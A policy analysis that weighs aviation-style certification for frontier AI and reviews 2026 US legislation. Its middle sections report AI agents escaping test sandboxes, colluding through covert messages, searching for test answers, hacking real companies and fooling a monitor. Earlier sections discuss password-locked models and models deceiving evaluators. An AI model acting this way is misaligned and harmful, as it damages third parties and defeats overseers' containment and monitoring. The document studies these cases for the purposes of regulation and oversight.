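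The same report grades 12 practical difficulties with its own scheme and calls five of them "deep", meaning that the scheme needs much more work before it can succeed. Two of these, writing a complete list of requirements and proving that a model meets them, are central to certification. The FAA has built up thousands of specific rules for airliners, such as one requiring emergency lights to work for at least ten minutes after a crash landing. The Airbus A380 needed only 32 special conditions on top of the standard rules, while an AI agency would have to write nearly everything as a special condition.

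### What 10,000 clean tests can prove

Aircraft engineers know the physics of a wing and can measure how often a pump fails. AI developers have no comparable theory of what a model will do, and they cannot easily measure how often it will do something dangerous.

Suppose Heron's testers send it 10,000 dangerous requests and it refuses every one. As in a drug trial, after *n* independent tests without a failure, the testers can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*, which here is 3 in 10,000. If users sent Heron 1,000 such requests a day, it could still fail about 110 times a year.

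The FAA's limit for a catastrophic failure is one in a billion flight hours. If a request is treated as equivalent to a flight hour, which is only a rough comparison, the bound from 10,000 tests is 300,000 times too high. Meeting the limit would take three billion tests without a failure. At a cent each, they would cost $30 million, which a frontier developer could afford. Making the tests independent would be harder. If the 10,000 requests consist of 200 basic tricks in 50 wordings each, they may provide little more evidence than 200 tests, and the bound would rise to about 1.5%.

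Aircraft makers do not fly three billion test hours either. They divide the problem into parts they can test. To show with 95% confidence that a flight computer fails no more than once in 100,000 hours, a company can run 300 of them for 1,000 hours each without a failure. If an aircraft carries two such computers and they fail independently, both will fail in the same hour only once in ten billion hours. Engineers also calculate the loads on a structure, test it beyond those loads, check software line by line against its requirements, and learn from years of service with similar parts, so they have much less to establish through test flights.

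AI developers can imitate the duplication. Heron might be trained to refuse dangerous requests and also have a separate filter and a system that monitors accounts. If each safeguard misses one dangerous request in 100 and their failures are independent, one in a million gets past all three. But the failures may not be independent, because a well-disguised request may fool every safeguard. If a request that gets past the first has an even chance of getting past each of the others, one in 400 gets past all three. Developers have no substitute yet for physics and line-by-line checking, because nobody can calculate from a model's weights how it will respond to a new request.

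The best reply is that the FAA already certifies software without knowing its failure rate. *Certified Safe* suggests that an AI agency could set a level of risk that is clearly unacceptable and require developers to stay as far below it as is reasonably practicable. The FAA also accepts looser figures for younger technologies. It licenses commercial rocket launches if the expected number of casualties is no more than 0.0001 per launch, or one for every 10,000 launches. But a certificate for Heron would give much less assurance than one for an airliner, and people who know how safe flying is might easily misread it.

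### When the user is the attacker

The 3/*n* rule assumes that future requests will resemble the tests, but attackers look for requests that do not. Aircraft designers mostly plan for bad weather, worn parts and honest mistakes, which do not adapt to their defences.

Aviation has some experience of deliberate attack. After the hijackings of September 2001, airlines fitted reinforced cockpit doors. The rules also require emergency access for the cabin crew in case the pilots collapse, which *Certified Safe* uses as an example of how regulators plan for specific dangers. In March 2015 a Germanwings co-pilot locked his captain out of the cockpit and flew into a mountain in the French Alps, killing all 150 people aboard. The designers had planned for an attacker in the cabin and a sick pilot in the cockpit, but a pilot who wanted to crash could use the lock to keep the crew out.

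A regulator can respond by testing for the worst behaviour that an attacker could produce. *Certified Safe* would have testers use every technique available to Heron's future users, including further training if customers will be able to do it. New techniques appear every month, so the certificate would be reliable only as long as someone kept repeating the tests. This approach is workable for known kinds of attack, and nuclear regulators already test guards against a specified attacker, but it gives little assurance about attacks that nobody has invented yet.

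Tests of a model may also give misleading results. Volkswagen put software in 11 million diesel cars that cut their emissions only during laboratory tests, and regulators learned the truth in 2015 when an employee disobeyed his supervisors and told them. *Certified Safe* warns that a developer could cheat similarly with a "password-locked" model, which hides an ability unless the request contains a password. A model might also behave better under test without anyone at the company intending it. In some experiments, language models have deceived the people evaluating them. With full access to the model, an agency could train it further on the dangerous task, which often brings out a hidden skill. The FAA's methods offer little help with this problem because aircraft parts do not behave better when they are being inspected.

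### Before the certificate and after the update

A model can do harm during training or while its developer uses it internally, whereas an aircraft can't hurt anyone while it is still being designed. *Certified Safe* answers part of this objection by proposing authorisation before training, which includes protection against theft. It also treats internal use as a form of deployment that needs approval, though the requirements could differ from those for a public release.

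Enforcement is the weak point, because a developer could copy an unapproved model to its own engineers' computers without attracting much attention, whereas an aircraft maker could hardly run an airline in secret. *Certified Safe* ranks this among its deep difficulties and relies largely on employees to report violations. It notes that the Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices American financial markets, paid informants more than $500 million in 2021. Rewards on that scale would help, although a company could limit how many people know about a violation.

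Models also change much more often than aircraft. *Certified Safe*, written in 2024, assumed that a developer would release a new generation every one to two years. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026 and released Mythos 5 two months later. In the scheme's defence, a computer can repeat most tests with little effort once they are written. A developer could also fix a flaw while the model stayed in use, if it told the agency and repeated a representative sample of the tests.

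However, lighter review for updates tempts companies to avoid full review. Devanney, a blogger hostile to the FAA, suggests that the cost of certifying a new aircraft may have led Boeing to put larger engines on the old 737 design. Boeing certainly wanted to keep pilots' retraining short, and the cost of a new certificate is a plausible second motive. An AI developer would likewise have a reason to present a new model as an update. Comparing each version with the last fully tested one, the remedy for predicate creep in medical devices, would help here too.

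Falling training costs pose a problem that aviation never had. According to figures in *Certified Safe*, the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months, and the computing power that a dollar buys doubles about every two years. Over four years, that makes a given model 64 × 4 = 256 times cheaper to train, so one that cost $150 million would cost about $600,000. The report itself cites a forecast that the cost will fall to $1 million by 2028 and below $100,000 before 2030. An agency that kept its threshold at 10²⁶ operations would miss many of these models, and one that lowered it would have far more developers to supervise. *Certified Safe* proposes several thresholds with increasingly strict duties, which would spread the work but not remove this trade-off. Anthropic's framework would not cover a cheap but dangerous model if the model's developer was too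 small.

### A tester who needs the maker

The FAA relied on Boeing's own employees to make many of the official findings on the 737 MAX, and a dangerous design got through. Under the proposal in *Certified Safe*, the developer would also run most of the tests. But the agency could keep secret which experiments it planned to repeat, and it would gradually build a collection of tests that no developer had seen. This would make it hard for a company to prepare a model just to pass the inspection.

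*Certified Safe* also argues that AI developers have more reason than Boeing to stay on good terms with their regulator. Boeing can sell one design for decades, while a developer that loses the agency's trust may see its next model delayed and fall behind within a year. This is a good argument about deliberate cheating, but it doesn't address honest mistakes that neither side notices.

Catching such mistakes takes experts, and government has few of them. About 5% of Americans with a doctorate in AI work for the government, compared with about 9% of all Americans with doctorates. *Certified Safe* suggests that trusted developers could take over more of the testing, so that only senior officials would need rare technical skills. That is a poor remedy because it closely resembles the arrangement that failed at Boeing. The paper's better suggestion is that a small staff, with only a few applications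 at a time, could examine each one closely with help from academics.

Amodei would also allow private evaluators under government supervision. *Certified Safe* doubts this would work, because a few projects a year could not support a competitive market. It adds that private evaluators would have little reason to share what they learned, and that the models are too valuable to hand over to small firms. The last objection is weaker, since evaluators could work on the developer's premises.

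### Learning without a crash

Aviation rules grew out of accidents that each killed hundreds of people at most and left wreckage for investigators to examine. Devanney counts 46,000 deaths in commercial aircraft crashes since 1960. Society could recover from each crash and change the rules afterwards, but an AI catastrophe might be too large for that.

*Certified Safe* calls a related mistake the "Lucretius problem", which is assuming that nothing can happen that is much worse than what has already happened. A regulator that wrote rules only in response to past AI incidents would make this mistake.

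Companies can still learn a lot from small failures if they share them. Issues in Science and Technology's *A Crash Course for Robotaxis* criticizes American regulators for treating each self-driving company's failures as that company's own problem. Waymo's cars illegally passed stopped school buses more than 20 times in a single school year. Aviation companies, by contrast, are expected to share information about serious hazards they find. If Heron's developer discovered a phrase that switches off its filter, the phrase might work on other companies' models too, and a duty to share it would protect all of them.

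AI has already produced many incidents that regulators can learn from. *The Watchtower Imperative* (Williams and Scurrell, 2026) cites the Stanford AI Index, which recorded 233 harmful AI incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025, though better reporting may explain part of the rise. Such incidents are fairly useful for preventing misuse, because a filter that fails against a petty criminal may fail against a terrorist for the same reason. They are much less useful for guarding against a model that behaves well until it can do serious damage, since that danger might produce no small accidents first. For that danger, nuclear regulators are a better guide than the FAA because they make companies plan for accidents that have never happened.

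Devanney rejects the comparison for a different reason. He doubts that the FAA has made flying much safer and credits manufacturers' fear of ending up like de Havilland. The British company built the first jet airliner, the Comet, and lost its lead after two of them broke up in flight in early 1954. Reputation surely matters, but Boeing survived the two 737 MAX crashes. Reputation is also a weaker safeguard for AI, because passengers know who built an aircraft that crashed, while the victim of a cyberattack may never learn which model the attacker used.

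### "A DMV for AI"

The argument reached a wider public in August 2026, after the investor Gavin Baker attacked Anthropic on a podcast co-hosted by David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser. Amodei replied on X that some people see all regulation as a brake on technology, while others see it as a check on corporate power. He called both views too simple because everything depends on what the rules contain.

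Sacks replied that a regulatory agency would be "a DMV for AI", referring to the state offices that issue driving licences and register cars, which Americans associate with long queues. He predicted that models would wait in line for approval and that America would fall behind China, which would not accept the same limits. He also accused Amodei of seeking regulatory capture. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, a blog post, adds that delaying a frontier model could do even more harm than delaying a treatment for a disease, because the model might speed up work across the whole economy.

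Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*, answered that plenty of industries thrive under safety rules. He cited a favourite joke of the computer scientist Stuart Russell, that a San Francisco sandwich shop has to obey more regulations than OpenAI or Anthropic, though he admitted that California's new law had made this less true. San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its rules, he wrote. He conceded that large chains probably find the rules easier to follow, but argued that the public is better off with food inspections than without them. He added that most people support licensing drivers and checking that cars are roadworthy.

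Kahn shows that regulation and competition can coexist, but he doesn't answer the point about queues. A restaurant needs permission to open but not to change its menu, whereas under a scheme like *Certified Safe* a developer would need permission for each major model. The wait would depend on the agency's capacity. If an agency could review 24 models a year and developers submitted 30, the backlog would grow by six a year. After two years, 12 models would be waiting and a new applicant would face a delay of six months. An agency with enough staff to review 30 would have no lasting backlog. The FDA's history suggests that governments can shorten such delays. *Certified Safe* reports that the median review of a new drug fell from 32.5 months in 1980 to 11 months in 2022, even though the agency approved many more drugs.

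Sacks's charge also fits Amodei's comparison better than it fits Anthropic's proposal. The proposal would let a developer release a model without waiting for anyone, so no queue would form.

Kahn pointed out that some Chinese rules, such as those on labelling AI-generated content, are already stricter than American ones. He did not mention that since 2023 China has also required companies to register many public chatbots and submit them to a security assessment, although officials there care a great deal about political content. His other example, that the United States won the Cold War while strictly regulating nuclear material, is weaker because the government's weapons programme did not have to wait for the licences that civilian reactors needed. The Chinese rules undermine Sacks's claim that China would accept no such constraints, but they do not show that an American review would be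 quick enough to preserve the country's lead.

### Testing after release

Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at Berkeley, thinks the debate about approval focuses on the wrong thing. In *We don't imprison humans preemptively based on the capability to commit crime*, Stoica (2026) argues that nobody can foresee every task, tool and setting in which people will use a model. A certificate issued in March would not cover a tool invented in June. He argues that governments should therefore regulate what AI systems do, much as they regulate people, through basic qualifications, liability for harm and continuing supervision. Under this "AI Safety Management System", as he calls it, tests before release would remain as a minimum, and companies that monitored their models and quickly disclosed and repaired faults would get some legal protection.

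Stoica co-founded Arena, a company that compares AI models, so he may have a commercial interest in continuous evaluation. His argument is still a good reason not to rely on a single test. His comparison with people is less convincing, because when the harm could be great enough, governments restrict dangerous abilities before anyone misuses them. A laboratory needs permission to keep certain deadly pathogens, however well its staff behave. Holding Heron's developer responsible after a pandemic would come too late to prevent the harm.

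His proposal is also closer to aviation practice than it appears. Alongside the certificates, the FAA already requires airlines to run safety management systems, in which they look for and correct hazards in their daily operations.

Williams and Scurrell propose three layers of outside evaluation: automated simulations, attacks by experts, and monitoring after release. They want evaluators to consider users' ages. They argue that developers test models as if every user were a healthy adult, although a ten-year-old may follow a dangerous instruction that an adult would ignore, and an older person with declining judgement may still control a large pension. Some harms, such as a teenager's growing dependence on an AI companion, take months to develop, so no test just before release could detect them.

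They report that only 9% of AI-based medical tools registered with the FDA have a plan for monitoring after release, which suggests that companies rarely do this well unless required to. They also cite a finding that attackers exploited 42% of a set of software vulnerabilities before the public knew about them, but this is less relevant because it describes software in general, not changes in how AI models behave. The framework is untested and deals mostly with everyday harms to individuals. It would catch a chatbot that gives children bad advice sooner than one that helps a biologist make a weapon, because the biologist would try to look like an ordinary researcher.

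All monitoring depends on access. Heron's developer can watch how people use the model on its own servers, repair the filter and withdraw the model if necessary, but it can do none of this for downloaded copies. The test before release is therefore the last one anybody can enforce for a model with published weights.

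## July to September 2026: AI agents enter outside systems and OpenAI changes its position

In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. OpenAI never intended to release the research model that was mainly responsible, so a test before release would not have covered it. Over the next two months Anthropic, Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also entered other organisations' systems during tests. On 9 September OpenAI asked for mandatory national safety rules.

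### How OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face

An agent is a model that uses software tools to work through a task on its own. OpenAI was measuring how well its agents could hack, using 898 tasks in which an agent has to exploit a flaw in a program and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they found a way to leave one another messages on an internal server, and later to get online. Some searched outside services for the answers to the test. They used login details exposed on the internet to get into dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained some private data.

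Nobody had told the agents to do this. OpenAI blames several things, including tasks that may have had no solution. Its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed in their messages came from that group. OpenAI also says that the agents rarely gave up and that earlier training had rewarded some kinds of cheating. A few agents refused to join in once they saw what the others were doing.

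The agents also lacked the safeguards that OpenAI puts on its public products. When the company later tested a model with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software, the tendency to break into infrastructure fell more than 100-fold. The incident therefore provides little evidence about how ChatGPT behaves for ordinary users. It provides much better evidence that a developer's internal tests can be more dangerous than its products, which is where most proposed rules begin.

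OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents earlier. In late May, one of its teams saw them exchanging messages and getting online. A monitoring tool raised an alarm on 27 June, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In early July the agents overloaded the internal server, and the security staff who repaired it did not know what their colleagues had seen in May. The tests resumed, and by 8 July the agents were online again. Hugging Face announced a break-in on 16 July, but OpenAI did not connect it with its own agents until 20 July. OpenAI's teams had failed to share what they knew, much as FAA offices had with the 737 MAX, and more tests of the AI model would not have fixed that.

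The Record reported that the two companies' first accounts of how the agents got in differed materially. Helen Toner, who runs a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, was among those who asked for far more detail (Forlini, 2026, *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*). OpenAI published a full technical report on 26 August, and two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, released their own study of the models' behaviour the same day. That is a respectable result, but it depended on OpenAI's consent, whereas the NTSB can investigate an air crash without the manufacturer's permission.

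OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". It paused part of the training of its next models and kept its largest planned training run on hold.

### Anthropic, Meta and Google

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed three cases it had found by reviewing 141,006 test runs. It added a fourth in September, in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. All four happened in hacking exercises built by an outside company, Irregular. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected.

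In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public library of code. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used login details leaked from one of them to enter a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target, copied user data and deleted records. An unreleased research model broke into outside accounts but stopped when it concluded that they were real. An early version of Opus 4.6 broke into third parties' systems after trying and failing to abandon its task.

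In July Anthropic described the cases as closer to operational failures, because the models repeatedly wrote that their surroundings were simulated. Anthropic withdrew that explanation in September, after its researchers restarted Mythos 5 from various points in the record and added clearer signs that the targets were real. The model mostly continued, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 had identified its target as a real company from the start and treated the attack as permitted. The research model may have stopped by chance, since it continued in most of the reruns.

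Anthropic's tests before release had not predicted any of this. The first three cases took up six of the 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. By the 3/*n* rule, a tester would need about 70,000 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing behaviour that rare even once. The rate is an average over several models and many exercises, and would be much higher for some of them. Testers found the behaviour easily once they knew what to look for. In a simulation modelled on the Mythos 5 case, that model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic also found that one of its new monitoring systems would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to conclude that nothing real was at stake.

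*Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage* (Chan, 2026) reports that two of the first three organisations had not noticed the intrusion. Regulators can't rely on victims to report such incidents, so developers have to be responsible for reporting them. California's SB 53 probably did not require any of these incidents to be reported, because nobody had died or been injured.

Meta confirmed in early August that one of its models had exploited a weakness in another company's service. Meta blamed the same mistake by Irregular, which replied that the model had not escaped from anything or done anything sophisticated (The Star, *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*, 2026). Irregular had left a way out open, an important difference from the OpenAI case, in which the agents defeated controls meant to contain them. In a letter to Mark Zuckerberg, Senator Blunt Rochester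 (2026) still questioned whether Meta's containment and monitoring were adequate.

Google's case took the longest to become public. In May, during another of Irregular's exercises, its Gemini model entered three companies' systems, once by guessing passwords and twice with login details it had found online. Irregular told Google in late July. Google confirmed the incidents only in mid-September, after questions from the Wall Street Journal, according to Gulf News' *Google Gemini breached three companies during cybersecurity test*. By then, Google had told the three companies and federal authorities.

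Google argued that it did not need to tell the public, because Gemini did no damage and withdrew each time it recognised a real company. It compared the episode to a bug bounty, in which researchers look for flaws and report them to the affected organisation, and said the model "acted appropriately" (Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL’s Gemini Breached Three Real Companies During Cybersecurity Test, Says Report*). Withdrawing is better than what Mythos 5 did. But companies that offer bug bounties invite researchers to test their systems, and these three had not invited Google. Anthropic's reruns also show that a model that stops once may not stop the next time, so three good outcomes are not enough to support Google's conclusion.

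One contractor's mistake thus affected three of the leading developers. Anthropic's and OpenAI's proposals for federal law both depend on outside evaluators, of which there are few. If all the developers use the same one, its errors will affect them all at once, like a faulty part fitted to every airliner. A regulator would have to inspect the evaluators' own security as well as their judgement. The incidents provide no evidence about biological weapons, and they don't show models pursuing aims of their own. In Anthropic's cases, the models were still trying to complete their assigned exercises. Some of OpenAI's agents drifted from their own tasks into helping the group, but the group was trying to pass a test.

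### What OpenAI asked for

Two weeks after OpenAI released its incident report, its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, published the "AI policy window" statement, which did not mention Hugging Face. He cited the abilities of Astra, the company's next model, and early signs that AI was speeding up AI research, with agents now able to do some tasks that take skilled researchers several days. He also cited an essay by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who had urged "extreme caution" about recursive self-improvement.

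Lehane wanted Congress to pass mandatory rules, based on what models can do, before it adjourned. The rules would apply only to "the handful of well-resourced laboratories" that build the most capable systems, and would exempt start-ups and researchers working far from the frontier. Until Congress passed them, OpenAI would support state laws. It would also work with other developers on voluntary standards, starting with monitoring models for misbehaviour, and promote compatible standards abroad.

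Lehane warned against turning safety rules into a policy against open models, whose weights anyone can download. He argued that most of them compete on cost and control and are not at the frontier, but he predicted that they would increasingly approach today's frontier. A rule based on capability would eventually have to cover some of them, and he did not say how it should treat those models.

OpenAI endorsed four California bills the same day. One would require age checks, parental controls and independent audits for companion chatbots that children use. Another would make companies that sell synthetic DNA, or the machines for producing it, follow federal screening standards. The other two, SB 813 and AB 1405, concern the people who audit AI.

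### California's rules for auditors

Newsom signed both audit bills on 9 September. SB 813 gives a state agency until 1 January 2028 to decide how it will designate "independent verification organisations", meaning auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. Applicants must describe the tests and measurements they would use. They may charge the companies they assess, but the fee may not depend on the result. The agency must have procedures for suspending an organisation, and must consider conflicts of interest, false statements and lapses in cybersecurity.

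No developer has to hire one of these organisations. The text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) states this, and the office of Senator Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, calls the scheme a "voluntary flexible framework". Technology trade associations still opposed it, according to a California State Assembly committee. The main incentive to hire one is legal. If someone sued over harm that Heron had caused, its developer could show the court an audit that met the state's standards, and the court would have to treat it as relevant, though not as conclusive.

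AB 1405 is stricter, but only towards auditors. From 1 January 2029, nobody may sell or carry out a "covered" audit without registering with the state. SB 813 uses that term for audits of the controls a company needs to comply with state law. Registered auditors must avoid financial interests that could affect their judgement, and may not negotiate for a job with a company while auditing it. An earlier version of the bill would have barred them from taking such a job for 12 months after the audit, according to the bill's history in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Anyone may report misconduct, and the state can remove an auditor from the register.

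California has begun to regulate auditors without requiring frontier developers to use them. Illinois will require audits from 2028 but does not regulate the auditors. The two laws could work together as a system, but the first Illinois audits are due before California has to open its register.

### What had changed since June

OpenAI's June blueprint had already proposed mandatory testing by CAISI, yearly audits and penalties for companies that break the rules. The September statement referred to the blueprint and added to it in three places.

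In June OpenAI wanted companies to report serious incidents involving "deployed models", which would have left out the model that broke into Hugging Face. Its clearest addition in September was a proposal that companies notify any organisation whose security their models bypass during development or testing, if the models gain access to protected systems or confidential data. It also wanted companies to be legally required to monitor models for such behaviour.

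OpenAI also became more willing to let states act. It still preferred that federal law require outside assessments, but it backed SB 813 in the meantime. Lehane acknowledged that the company had previously declined to endorse some of the four bills. He neither repeated nor withdrew the June proposal that federal law should displace state laws on the same risks.

In the third addition, which could matter most, OpenAI asked governments to set "shared safety bars for when and how development should slow or stop". In June it had wanted CAISI to inform decisions about the pace of development, but had not suggested any such limit. Lehane did not say who would enforce one. He promised that OpenAI itself would slow down or stop if it could not make a system safe. Under the June plan, no one outside the company could block a release, and the September statement did not change that. If Congress adopted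 a safety bar, it would have to give some authority the power to block releases, which the blueprint denies to CAISI.

### Why OpenAI moved

The incidents explain part of the shift. The proposed duty to notify affected organisations matches the Hugging Face case so closely that the case very probably prompted it. But OpenAI had proposed compulsory testing, the core of its position, on 2 June, before any of these incidents became public, so they cannot be the reason for that proposal.

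The effect of public pressure is hard to separate from that of the evidence, since both came from the same events. Critics treated the break-in as proof that the danger was real (Common Dreams), and senators were asking questions. Pressure probably affected the timing and tone of OpenAI's statement. It does not explain why OpenAI stopped short of supporting a power to block releases, which would have impressed its critics more than anything the statement did include.

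Fear of state laws explains OpenAI's June blueprint better than its actions in September. A company that mainly wanted to escape state regulation would hardly endorse four more state bills. However, OpenAI gave up little by endorsing them. All four had already passed the legislature, and Newsom signed two of them on the day of the endorsements. The audit bills put no duties on developers, and the DNA bill regulates a different industry. Only the bill on children's chatbots seems likely to bind OpenAI.

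Competition from rivals may best explain why OpenAI asked for common limits. OpenAI said that its pause in training had come at significant cost. Suppose a pause costs a developer $100 million if its rivals also pause, but $500 million if customers move to a rival that doesn't. A developer that values the added safety at $300 million will pause only if the others have to as well, so it can sincerely want a law that it would also profit from. Anthropic had asked for stronger rules three months earlier, and by September it too supported a coordinated slowing of frontier development, which Amodei discussed in an essay that month. Google's case cannot have influenced OpenAI's statement, because the public learned of it only nine days later.

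The White House gave OpenAI another reason to change its position. It had already restricted models from both companies in June without a settled procedure. In August it met the leading developers about the voluntary review that Trump had ordered, but kept the rules private, which annoyed smaller developers (Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*). On the day of OpenAI's statement, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) asked Trump to publish the rules. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, said the arrangement amounted to a licensing regime that Congress had never authorised. A published law that let the government only recommend changes would give OpenAI more freedom than this arrangement.

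### The other developers and the White House Accord

Google, Meta and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, backed voluntary measures. In June, Google welcomed the voluntary federal review as an important step, according to Fortune (2026). On 29 September its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, as did Zuckerberg, Musk, Amodei, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. Trump had ordered federal agencies that day to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". Zuckerberg called the Accord "a significant positive step" in a post quoted by The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*.

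Signing the Accord does not show whether a company supports a law, since Anthropic and OpenAI signed it while asking for binding rules. Microsoft did not sign, but that is no evidence that it opposes regulation. Google signed Europe's Code of Practice and Meta refused, which is better evidence of how each responds when a government has powers to back its requests.

Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control that each company should set up:

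1. internal controls that monitor what models can do and how they behave, during training and in use, and that keep them from hacking into systems in unintended ways;
2. an internal team that checks whether those controls work and that someone fixes any problems;
3. an independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the same controls;
4. an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them.

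The first layer responds directly to the summer's incidents. It goes further than many of the proposed laws because it covers training as well as products. But the Accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and said the companies should police themselves. The Accord appoints no common auditor and prescribes no testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, so two companies could pass very different audits. The signatories thought only that it might make sense to turn the measures into law over time.

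The law firm Crowell & Moring notes in *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) that President Biden obtained similar promises from AI companies in 2023. The firm also sees a legal risk in the signatories' plan to meet regularly and agree on standards. Plaintiffs have already sued developers under antitrust law for allegedly coordinating the pace of AI development. A statute could remove that risk by requiring the cooperation instead of leaving it voluntary.

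On 3 December officials and the companies agreed on dates. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce how it will put the controls in place. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards, and will "aim" to have its board committee meet to review compliance, according to a White House statement reported by Reuters. The Accord provides no penalty for missing these dates, but if a company wrote the Accord's controls into its published safety framework, California could enforce them under SB 53.

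## October 2026: competing bills and the charge of self-interest

The White House Accord left Congress to decide whether to turn the companies' promises into law. On 16 October, less than three weeks after Amodei signed the accord, Politico reported that Anthropic had been quietly offering members of Congress its own bill. The draft would let a court stop a dangerous model only if a disaster was imminent, and it would override some of the state laws that Anthropic had defended in June. Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) described the bill as an effort to concentrate power in one agency of a fairly friendly federal government.

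### The House bill and the Senate talks

Congress could already compare it with the Great American AI Act, a 269-page draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, had released on 4 June. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*, the draft's safety rules covered companies that developed the most powerful models and had more than $500 million in yearly revenue. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) explains that these companies would have had to hire auditors licensed by the director of CAISI.

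The draft would also have barred states for three years from regulating how companies build models. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that 203 state lawmakers signed a letter against this ban. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed, but thought the ban made it worse than no law.

*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the draft's writers split it up because as many as eight committees would have had to consider it. The rules on catastrophic risk became the US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Obernolte and Trahan introduced on 23 July. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and imposes more duties on larger developers.

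- *Every developer* of such a model must publish a report on it by the day of release and tell the Commerce Department about critical safety incidents within 72 hours.
- *Large developers*, with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI spending over three years, must also publish a safety framework and hire an auditor every year to check that they follow it.
- *Very large developers*, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending over three years, must also engage a licensed verifier. At least every six months, the verifier judges whether the company's safeguards are good enough, including those for models it uses only internally.

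The verifier's job is much broader than that of the Illinois auditor, who checks only whether a company did what it promised. Under the bill, safeguards are good enough if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The FDA also weighs a drug's benefits against its risks, but it has trial data on both. A verifier who expected a model to cure several diseases could accept a considerable risk of a pandemic, and nobody could show that the calculation was wrong. People harmed in a catastrophe could not sue a verifier who had missed the danger, except for wilful misconduct, so the main penalty for poor work would be losing the licence.

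The Commerce Secretary could suspend a model's development, release or internal use after finding an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order would take effect at once and last up to 45 days, during which a court could hear only constitutional objections. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it after making a new finding. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day, and wilful violators could go to prison for up to ten years.

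On 15 September OpenAI said it supported parts of the FRONTIER Act, including its mandatory outside assessments, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. This leaves open whether OpenAI supports the emergency orders, and its June blueprint would have given the government no power to block a release.

Senators were separately negotiating a draft bill that would have created a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent harm. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reported that the Commerce Secretary might be able to demand proof of those steps. The draft would also have overridden state AI laws and let the government block unsafe models, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). Everett and Gold's *Bipartisan AI safety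 talks stall out in Senate* (2026) reported that talks between the Republican Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar had stalled by the end of September.

### What Anthropic's draft would allow

Anthropic has not published its draft, so outsiders know it through Politico's account, which other outlets have relayed. Business Today gives one of the fuller versions. The draft's main terms compare with those of the House bill as follows.

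| | FRONTIER Act, as introduced | Anthropic's draft, as reported |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers that train models above 10²⁶ operations, in three tiers | Frontier developers; exact thresholds not reported |
| Who examines them | Verifiers licensed by the Commerce Department, for the top tier | Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department |
| Size of harm that counts | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage | The same |
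| Causes that count | Chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapons; cyberattacks and serious crimes by a model acting alone; loss of control | Biological weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control |
| Who can stop a model | The Commerce Secretary | A federal judge in Washington, at the Commerce Department's request |
| State laws overridden | Those on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports | The same three subjects |

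Mother Jones correctly objected that the government could do nothing about a model that might kill only a few people. But the important change is the word "imminent", because the figures were already in California's SB 53, whose definition Anthropic had recommended in June.

In June, the trigger was a "significant" risk of catastrophe that remained after the safeguards, and imminence mattered only for emergency measures before a court had ruled. The October draft reportedly requires imminence for every stop. Suppose a verifier finds that Heron, the hypothetical model with the leaky filter, helps with a biological weapon once in 50 attempts, but nobody knows of a terrorist who is trying. The risk is arguably significant, but whether it is imminent depends on whether "imminent" means that the danger exists now or that an attack is about to happen. The FRONTIER Act defines an imminent catastrophic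 risk as a "present or impending" one, which favours the first reading and could cover Heron. If Anthropic's draft lacks a similar definition, a judge might well choose the second reading, and the government would then be unable to stop Heron until someone was planning an attack.

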